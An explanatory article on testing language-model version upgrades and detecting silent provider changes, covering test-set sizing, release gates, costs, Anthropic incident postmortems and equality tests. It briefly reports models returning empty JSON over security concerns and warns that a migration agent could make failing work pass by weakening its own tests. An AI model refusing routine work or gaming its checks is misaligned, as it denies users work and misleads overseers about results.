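A regression set should start with a random sample of real requests, because invented test cases tend to be tidier than real ones. The team then adds hand-picked cases, such as requests where a mistake would do serious damage, requests that led to complaints, and unusual formats. The team should score the two groups separately, since only the random sample can be used to estimate how often live requests will fail. The hand-picked cases matter because a random sample easily misses rare requests. A sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing a type of request that makes up 1% of traffic, and a 74% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%.

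Each test case also needs a way to judge whether the answer is correct. The old version's answers are the easiest reference to obtain, but comparing against them counts the new version's corrections as errors. Code can check whether an output is valid JSON or whether a total adds up. A person or another model has to judge open-ended answers, and Google Cloud recommends making sure that a judge model's ratings agree with people's. If an application searches documents or chains several prompts together, Google Cloud also recommends test data for each part, so that the team can see which one got worse.

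A test set goes out of date as users start asking for other things. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on running language models in products, recommends testing every update on both a persistent test set and a fresh one drawn from changed conditions. Teams would also be wise to keep their tests in their own files. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the shutdown of GPT-5, so anyone who kept their GPT-5 tests there had to move the tests and the application at about the same time.

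Software teams have long rerun old tests on new code, but doing so for someone else's language model is fairly recent. In 2021, *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!* by Xie and colleagues took the idea of negative flips from image classifiers and applied it to language models. In 2023, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* by Ma, Yang and Kästner examined models that change behind an API. It found that silent updates often made existing prompts perform worse, and it recommended regression testing and version control but did not give teams a procedure to follow.

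### Contracts and gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for moving to a new version. A team first writes production contracts, which are rules for the model's behaviour, each with a measurable threshold. It then groups its test cases by the kind of risk they cover and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the thresholds. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the release until someone reviews the failure and changes the prompt, changes the workflow or switches to a fallback.

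One example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON must be valid, and none of its code may fail the security checks. A new version that wrote better database code but sometimes produced invalid JSON would be rejected, even if its average score was higher.

To try out the framework, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They entered each prompt by hand in Claude's web interface, three to five times, for seven models from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The authentication and SQL functions stayed stable, while the JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and three models returned empty JSON because of security concerns.

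This shows that a small team can write such contracts and that the contracts detect real differences between models. It is much weaker evidence that gates lead to better decisions, because the researchers never moved a live application and so could not check whether a gate would have stopped the right releases. Some comparisons were also between a small model and a large one, which is not an update. One SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and the researchers suggest that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. With so few runs, chance is at least as likely, and the researchers saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They also cite Chen and colleagues' programming result for GPT-4 as drift without a version change, although it came from two dated snapshots.

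Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition. A threshold means little without the number of cases. For example, a gate that requires more than 95% of 100 cases to pass would block a version whose true pass rate is 96% about 37% of the time, and would let through a version whose true rate is 93% about 16% of the time. If the gate requires all of 300 cases to pass, an old version that gets 1% of cases wrong would fail about 95% of the time. A team should therefore run the gate on the old version first. If customers are happy with that version and it can't pass, the threshold is wrong.

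### How many cases are enough

Suppose a team tests 300 representative cases and the new version breaks none of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099**

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. For an application with 100,000 requests a day, that still allows about 1,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean cases can't establish that. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

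| Cases tested, none broken | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 100,000 requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same mix as live traffic. Sixty requests run five times each are not 300 independent cases, and a sample from a Monday morning may not represent weekend traffic well.

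Three hundred cases are probably plenty for a tool that suggests titles, but a tool that issues refunds needs more. It is impractical to read 30,000 answers by hand, so a team that needs the larger samples in the lower rows of the table has to rely on automatic checks or gather the remaining evidence slowly from live traffic.

### Running both versions and reading what broke

OpenAI suggests that a team first test the old model with its existing prompt and settings. The team then switches to the new model, changing nothing else, and does another run with the reasoning level one step lower. After that, it tests the smallest fix for any failure it has found. It tests new features last, in a separate run.

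The paired test from the previous section can then show whether the average changed, and repeated runs can separate cases the new version broke from those that failed by chance. Someone still has to read the negative flips and decide how bad they are. Abbas and colleagues distinguish failures that can reasonably be given a price, such as a mistaken refund, from those that nobody should trade against savings, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. The second kind gets a fixed limit that no improvement elsewhere can offset, so a version that leaks one medical record fails even if it fixes fifty clumsy answers.

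They also propose a simple measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For each case, the team records whether the system answered, declined, passed the case to a person or took an action, then counts how many cases changed category between versions. If 12 of 300 did, the rate is 4%, and those 12 are good ones to read first. The measure will miss a refund of the wrong amount, because a refund counts as an action whatever the amount.

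### Testing only the risky cases

Grading takes time, so a team would like to predict which cases a new version is likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested how far that is possible. Their five main updates were Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They added Llama 2 to 3 as an extreme case because the new model was much stronger. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new version got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly.

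Some signals come from a single version. Confidence is the probability the model gave its chosen option or, in longer answers, the average probability it gave its own words. Margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely options, and attention entropy measures how widely the model spread its attention over the text. Other signals compare the versions. One is the difference between the probabilities they give the options or each next token. Likelihood drift measures how much more probability one version gives an answer than the other does. Representation drift measures how much the model's internal numbers differ between versions.

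To score a signal, Sheng and Lu used the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen broken case above a randomly chosen unbroken one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. These are the ranges over the five main updates for the new version's confidence, and for likelihood drift on the new version's answers:

| Benchmark | Confidence, old version right | Confidence, all cases | Likelihood drift, all cases |
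|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 | n/a |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 | n/a |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 | 0.52–0.76 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.51–0.72 |

The promising results in the first column cover only cases that the old version got right, which a team can identify only if it knows the correct answers. Over all cases, confidence on MMLU-Pro is only slightly better than guessing, probably because low confidence points to errors of every kind, including the many that the old version also made.

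On MMLU-Pro, comparing the two versions' probabilities for the options worked better without the correct answers, at 0.67 to 0.77. Customers of a closed API can do something similar by checking whether the two versions' final answers differ. Running both versions on every case is often cheaper than grading every case, and if the answers to a case match, the new version can't have broken it.

Testing only the inputs that were hard for the old version doesn't work. Low confidence in the old version predicted what an update would break fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the scores were between 0.44 and 0.64, so for some updates the programs that broke were ones for which the old version had relatively high confidence.

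In their fallback test, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. They reported three examples and compared confidence with a signal based on both versions:

| Update and benchmark | Broken cases | Caught by confidence | Caught by comparing versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 26 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 0 | 5 |

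Picking 10% of requests at random would have caught about a tenth of the broken cases, so the signals do better than chance. But even the better signal in each row missed at least 60% of the broken cases, and the researchers knew which was better only after seeing the results. Sending a request back also loses any improvement the new version made on it, so accuracy rose clearly only in the Gemma example, by 1.8 points.

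A team that tested only the riskiest tenth of its cases would therefore miss most of what broke. It also couldn't estimate the overall failure rate, because its sample would no longer be representative. Risk signals are more useful for deciding which cases to read first. A team can also include more risky cases in its sample, as long as it records how many it added and weights the results accordingly. These figures come from small models that answered without a reasoning phase, and they may not carry over to a large commercial model.

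### Revising the prompts

OpenAI and Google Cloud both advise running the tests before changing the prompts. OpenAI adds that each edit should fix a failure the team has measured, because after a complete rewrite the team can't tell what caused the next problem.

Old prompts often contain corrections for faults that the new model doesn't have. It is best to delete these corrections, because they can cause new problems. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that instructions to verify work, written for earlier models, make Claude Opus 5 check too much.

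Sometimes a prompt instruction no longer controls the behaviour in a new version, and the developer has to change a setting instead. Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction to answer without deliberating first, but in Anthropic's tests such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The developer has to lower the effort setting. Otherwise, a request with a tight output limit may return no text, because thinking counts towards the limit and can use all of it.

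GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when it could have made an assumption. That may be an improvement in a chat, but an overnight job will stop and wait when nobody is there to answer. OpenAI offers text that developers can add to their prompts to encourage the model to carry on, including an instruction not to introduce warnings or approval steps because of hypothetical risks. That instruction may suit a coding assistant that works on a separate copy of the files, but a team whose agent can delete customer records should think hard before using it.

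Every revision also makes the test set less reliable, because the team is fitting its prompt to those cases. Part of the set should stay unused until the end. The upper bounds given earlier apply only to cases that played no part in the tuning. A team that tunes on 200 of its 300 cases has 100 left, which gives a bound of 3%.

### A small share of live traffic

Google Cloud puts load testing before any live trial, to check that the new version can handle the volume. Customers who reserve capacity will temporarily need extra, because both versions have to run at once.

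In shadow mode, the most cautious kind of live trial, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This roughly doubles the bill and doesn't show how users would react to the new answers. If the application is an agent, developers first need to disconnect or simulate the new version's tools, as in OpenAI's replays, because otherwise both versions would carry out actions such as placing orders.

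In a canary release, a small group of users gets the new version's answers. If an application receives 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version handles 3,000 requests in three days. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the new version fails 1% of the time, about 30 requests will go wrong in those three days, compared with about 3,000 if the application had switched all its requests at once. A canary release is of little use without automatic checks or users who complain, because unnoticed failures aren't counted.

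For an A/B test, Google Cloud suggests measuring thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, or how often people override or edit the model's output. A team relying on ratings alone would have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update. For work software, the rate of overrides and edits seems the most informative measure, since people rarely correct an answer that was good enough.

The team should assign whole conversations, rather than single requests, to a version so that nobody gets two different models in one exchange. It should also decide beforehand which result will stop the trial. If the live results differ greatly from the earlier tests, Google Cloud advises writing new tests that cover the gap and going back to the offline stage.

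### Switching, and keeping a way back

When a team moves to the new model, it should change the model name, prompt and settings together, and be able to reverse all three with a single switch. Otherwise, if it returns to the old model in a hurry, it may run that model with a prompt written for the new one. The team should also check that the new model's rate limit is high enough. Fable 5.2 has its own limit, separate from the one that Fable 5 and 5.1 share, so traffic that fit within the old limit may exceed the new one.

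Going back to an older model can be more expensive than moving to a newer one. Claude models return blocks of their reasoning, which the customer's program sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from them. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.1, but not the reverse. If a conversation moves back to Fable 5.1, the API drops the newer blocks and the request still succeeds. Anthropic warns that the first turn after the switch may be slower and more expensive. Unless the fault is serious, the team can avoid this by letting open conversations finish on Fable 5.2 and starting new ones on Fable 5.1.

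A team can return to the old version only until the provider retires it. With 60 days' notice, a team that spends two weeks on the inventory and tests, two on prompts and one on a canary release has 25 days left in which to go back. Starting three weeks later leaves only four days. After retirement, the fallback has to be another live model, which needs its own tests. Any automatic fallback that still names the retired model will fail when triggered.

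### What a move costs

Published measurements of the full cost of a migration, including staff time, seem to be rare. The providers' guides do not include any, but they give enough information to estimate how the API bill will change.

A new tokenizer can change what an application costs to run even if the price per token stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 turns the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6, which Willison pointed out amounts to a price increase of about 30% at the same list price. The increase depends on the text. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* quotes a range of 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for Opus 4.7.

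Anthropic also gives a lower price for Sonnet 5 of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, against $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5.5 has the same tokenizer and the same prices as Sonnet 5, apart from cached text. Take an application that handles 100,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens as Sonnet 4.6 counts them:

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost a day |
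|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,000 | 500 | $1,350 |
| Sonnet 5.5, same text | 2,600 | 650 | $1,170 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with 180 tokens of thinking | 2,600 | 830 | $1,350 |

The price per token falls by a third, but the bill falls by only 13%. Sonnet 5.5 also thinks by default, unlike Sonnet 4.6, and an average of 180 thinking tokens per request cancels the remaining saving. Images can raise the bill further, since a 2000 × 1500 image takes about 2.5 times as many tokens on Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI offers a discount on the repeated part of a prompt, which it stores in a cache. From GPT-5.6 onwards, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and a prompt with a long fixed opening and a changing end may stop benefiting from it.

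The test requests are cheap by comparison. If each request uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, running 300 cases once on both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 costs $54, and running 30,000 cases costs $5,400. These figures exclude the cost of grading the answers.

The cost of people's time can easily outweigh all of this. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding the cost of retries, human review and failures to the price of the model. Suppose a new version saves $200 a day on 100,000 requests, but the share that needs human review rises from 2% to 2.5%. At $1 each, the 500 extra reviews cost $500 a day, so the new version costs $300 a day more overall.

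Coding agents can now take over some of the work. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have a command for migrating a project to a newer model, and *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* is largely a set of instructions for such an agent. OpenAI tells the agent not to make a failing migration pass by loosening the required output format or removing tools. Even with that instruction, a person should control the test set and its thresholds, because an agent that can edit them could also weaken them.

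## Detecting a change that nobody announced

A team that has tested and pinned a new version may still find, months later, that its answers have changed. The first thing to check is whether the name the team calls is really an alias. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, but the name was an alias, so it may have pointed to a different version the second time.

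If the model name refers to a fixed snapshot, the weights should be the same, and the cause probably lies in the serving infrastructure. Anthropic now tells customers this, but in April 2024 it was more confident that its servers were not the cause. When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (reposted in Willison, 2024). In September 2025, Anthropic described three places in its infrastructure where drift had occurred.

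### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the serving infrastructure made several Claude models perform worse in August and early September 2025, while their names stayed the same.

The first problem was a routing error on 5 August, which sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to Anthropic servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August (InfoQ, 2025).

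The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted could still be much smaller. If 0.8% of conversations are misrouted, someone who starts 45 of them has about a 30% chance of hitting at least one. On other companies' clouds, the problem affected only 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

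On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. People who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

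The last fault, from about the same date, was the hardest to find. Before choosing a token, the sampling code narrows the choice to the few most likely ones, using an approximate search because it is faster. New code from Anthropic triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates such code for the TPU, and the search sometimes returned the wrong tokens. Some steps also used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps, and the best one could be dropped. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks. Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing error.

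Even the diagnosis came in stages. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic checks changes to its servers with benchmarks, spot checks and a limited first rollout. These missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token early in an answer. Under the company's privacy rules, engineers also could not read conversations that users had not reported. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and reports seemed to contradict each other because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. According to The Decoder, the team identified the problems only after numerous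 reports from users.

At first, the routing error would have been too small for most benchmarks to detect. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests affected, accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, and a tester would need nearly a million cases from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 cases from each period would be enough. But because routing was sticky, a test run as one long session might never have reached the wrong servers.

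Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous monitoring of the live service and better debugging tools. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This check should catch the Thai letters if they return, but not other kinds of fault.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code began reporting that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the software around the model:

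| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but weaker answers |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Strict word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The deletion was meant to happen once, when a user came back to an old session, but a bug repeated it for the rest of that session. Anthropic's reviewers and automated tests missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid it from staff, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing any harm. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines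 from the prompt one at a time.

InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. The company promised to have more staff use the public build, run broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and slow its rollouts, among other remedies. The first seems the most valuable because it deals with a whole class of faults.

The API was unaffected, so a developer who reran a fixed set of API requests in March would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary. To detect this kind of change, a test has to run through the same product that people use for their work.

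### Comparing two samples of text

Customers can't inspect a provider's router or compiler, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample whose API responses reveal which route a request took. Customers can only send prompts and study the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalizes this as a test of whether two collections of answers come from the same distribution.

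Their standard test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short piece of text from Wikipedia. The tester collects ten answers to each prompt, up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. The reference sample can come from published weights or, for a closed model, from the same API at an earlier date. For each prompt, the test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position, and then calculates:

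**distance = match within the first sample + match within the second − 2 × match between them**

If nothing has changed, answers from different dates are as similar as answers from the same date, so the distance is close to zero.

In an invented example, a team sends a prompt that calls for a one-word verdict ten times in March and gets seven "yes" and three "no". In June it gets three "yes" and seven "no". Pairs of answers from the March sample match 53.3% of the time, as do pairs from June. Pairs with one answer from each month match 42% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.533 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.227.

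To judge whether 0.227 is large, the team repeatedly splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance. About 18% of these splits produce a distance at least this large, so the p-value is 0.18 and the shift could easily be chance. If five different prompts each shift by this much, and the team splits the answers to each prompt separately, the p-value falls to about 0.008, which is why the test spreads its requests over many prompts.

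Gao and colleagues ran simulations with open-weight models, allowing the test to raise false alarms 5% of the time. Its median detection rate for quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) was 77.4%. It also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning more than half the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference few customers would mind.

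They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter threshold of 1% and two acceptable references. The most expensive audit cost $0.93. Eleven of the 31 services differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity failed on every model tested, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, a company co-founded by Liang, passed every test. The paper discloses that connection and says Together did not see the work before its release. The paper's data and code are public, so others can check the result.

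A large distance doesn't mean that the answers got worse, because fixing a bug would set off the same alarm as introducing one. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the difference in accuracy.

### Tracking a single probability

Estimating the probability of a token from a model's text takes many samples, but some APIs can return the logarithm of that probability directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token of output, record the log probabilities, and compare their averages over time. They report that this detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

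Suppose a change lowers the probability of a certain first word from 90% to 88%. A tester who sees only the text would need about 3,800 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the API also returns log probabilities, the tester can see the word's average log probability fall from −0.105 to −0.128. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the server doesn't always do its calculations in the same order. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, then with 20 requests on each date the difference would be about seven times its standard error, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

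This makes the method a good early warning for anyone who wants to check many services every hour. It can also be too sensitive, since moving a model to different chips may shift the probabilities slightly without changing any answer that a customer cares about. The method works only if the API returns log probabilities, and many APIs do not.

A tester who can't see token probabilities can regain some of the sensitivity by finding prompts where two words are almost equally likely to start the answer. Suppose a change to the model shifts their probabilities from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5. Detecting that shift at a temperature of 1 takes about 6,300 answers from each date. A temperature of 0.1 widens the split to about 73–27, so 65 answers from each date are enough. This doesn't work on newer models that reject a custom temperature.

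### Finding out what changed

Customers can't use either of these tests to find out whether the model has become more dangerous, more flattering or just more likely to use commas. For that, the tester has to use prompts that target particular behaviour and grade the answers. Kaplan's instrument from October 2026 does this for a few traits, and its main merit is that Kaplan measured its errors before using it.

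The instrument tests two traits, accepting human oversight and declining unneeded power, with 180 prompts each (30 questions in six wordings). A third set has 35 harmful requests. Another model sorts the replies into categories, and the result is the change in the share that counts as aligned. As a null test, Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found no difference beyond the noise. Kaplan then fine-tuned copies of the model on increasing doses of harmful advice to see how much real change it takes to shift the result. The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the grader, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better grader would.

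In a preliminary run over seven traits, the overall score stayed the same although scores for individual traits changed. A team that watches one number for "safety" could miss such a change, just as a team watching average accuracy misses negative flips. Kaplan tested the instrument on two small open models with deliberately induced changes, so its performance on a provider's real, unannounced update is unknown. The instrument also measures only the traits somebody thought to include, and it takes more work than a test that needs no grading.

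### Asking which model is answering

A reseller may also have replaced the model that its customers are paying for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They tested 24 combinations of reseller and model with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model it has learned to recognise. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised.

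The researchers also measured the tools' error rates on services that they had set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly accused an honest service 3% of the time and Model Equality Testing 4.67% of the time. Both sometimes accepted a substitute as genuine:

| Advertised model | Model actually running | Missed by LLMmap | Missed by Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 5% | 18% |
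| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 17% |

One would expect any test to distinguish GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, from GPT-5. Gao and colleagues had found that their test caught every model replacement outside the Llama family. The prompts and the number of answers evidently matter a lot, so a team should measure error rates on its own setup instead of copying them from a paper.

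Some of the fingerprint matches are also doubtful. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up on standard tasks. That seems hard to believe of so small a model. It is at least as likely that the resellers were running a model the tool had not been trained to recognise, and that the tool reported the closest match.

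The fingerprint test also missed differences in performance. Three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's own API. The researchers guess that the resellers had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort.

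### Providers that try not to be caught

All these methods work best when the change affects every request and nobody is hiding it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider how a provider could hide that it is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It could quantize the advertised model instead of replacing it, use the cheaper model for only a random share of requests, recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model, or stop returning information such as log probabilities.

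Random substitution is particularly effective against Model Equality Testing because the distance it measures is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted. If only 10% of requests go to the cheaper model, the distance is 1% of what a full replacement would produce. Accidental misrouting is hard to detect for the same reason. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as in early August 2025, the distance would have been about 1/16,000 of the distance between the two kinds of server, which is too small to detect with a sample of 250 answers.

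A customer can estimate the share of its requests that a reseller diverts to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models by comparing a reseller's answers with fingerprints collected from reference services. Benchmark questions are easy to recognise, so prompts from the customer's own work are a better choice if it fears that the reseller will evade the test.

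Stronger remedies need the provider's help. Cai and colleagues evaluated trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which program is running. Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same without special chips, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image network with 68 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

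### How many alarms are real

A team that runs a test every week will get false alarms even if the test works as designed. At the 4.67% false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, the team should expect two or three a year and has about an 8% chance of getting through a year without any. If the model changes in one week out of 50 and the test catches 81% of changes, only about 26% of alarms are real.

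Repeating the test after each alarm raises that to about 86%, provided the two results are independent. They won't be if both use the same small reference sample and that sample happened to be unusual. Users can check for this by collecting several reference samples on different days while the model is working well, and testing them against each other. If the test finds a "change" between two good days, it is likely to find one between other dates too, even if the model hasn't changed.

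### An effect that fell to exactly zero

In June 2026, Liu reported a silent update to a pinned OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. DeepSeek's chat model answered each task using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o served as the judge and compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy. The program then raised or lowered the chosen strategy's weight, which set how often it would be used. Liu trained these weights on one kind of task, then on another, and measured how much the earlier training changed the final weights. A result of 0 means no effect, and Liu treats about 0.5 and above as substantial.

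In May, eight runs of an experiment gave results between 0.74 and 1.74, with an average of 1.176. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same model identifier and got zero in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

With eight runs on each side, chance cannot explain the difference. But repeating the runs would not reveal a fault that all eight June runs shared, and the zeros suggest there was one. The program picks strategies at random and changes their weights by several percent after each verdict, so the weights would end up uneven even if the judge's preferences were completely different. If the judge rejected every new answer, the result would still be roughly 0.1, because different strategies would have come up in different phases. We would expect repeated exact zeros if the weights never changed, for instance because the program received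 no readable verdicts.

Other results in the same paper also suggest a problem in the experiment's own software. Liu excluded another batch of GPT-4o results of 0.0, calling them a "data artifact". Zeros made up 83% of 30 runs with a model from Alibaba and 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek's model judged itself. Models from three companies could each produce this many zeros, but a single software problem would explain them all.

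On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name, and the effect was back. Five runs with the original settings averaged 1.254, and five with a different rule for updating the weights averaged 1.007. If OpenAI altered the model after May, it must have changed it back within weeks.

Liu also sent the requests through resellers rather than directly to OpenAI, using api2d for the May and June batches and DMXAPI for the 27 June runs. The paper describes a DMXAPI run as an official API replication in one place but says elsewhere that nobody had attempted an official replication. Given what Zhang and colleagues found, api2d could have switched to another model in June without OpenAI changing anything. But a working substitute would still have produced verdicts, so a switch explains the zeros only if the program couldn't read the format of its replies. An outage, an exhausted account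 or a change in the reseller's response format would explain them just as well.

The deciding check is to count the readable verdicts in the raw responses from June. If there are hardly any, the result is an artifact. If the verdicts are there and the weights did change, the next step is to send the same set of comparisons several times to OpenAI and both resellers within the same hour. This is possible until OpenAI retires the snapshot on 14 January 2027. This test could show that a reseller differs from OpenAI now, but only saved responses can show what api2d was serving in June. As things stand, the case is poor evidence that OpenAI changed a pinned model.

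### When users say a model has got worse

Most people who suspect a change are relying on an impression that the model used to be better, not on an experiment. That impression can easily form when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each give a model 20 tasks a day, and it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. On any given day, about 32,000 people will see it fail at least eight times. If a small share of them post about it, a reader will find hundreds of independent reports of a sudden decline.

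A different answer to a repeated question does not prove that the model has changed. In Nicholson's tests of gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7, nearly 99% of repeated runs gave a new wording.

People also change how they use a model. Someone who finds that it handles easy tasks well will start giving it harder ones. If it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%, the success rate falls from 82% to 70%. A growing software project has the same effect, because requests involve more code as it grows.

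Users' expectations can also make an unchanged model seem worse. A new model impresses people by doing things its predecessor couldn't, but after a month they take those abilities for granted and notice the failures. If they read that others have seen a decline, each failure looks like confirmation. Users can guard against this by saving answers from a good week, mixing them with recent ones, removing the dates and asking a colleague to grade them.

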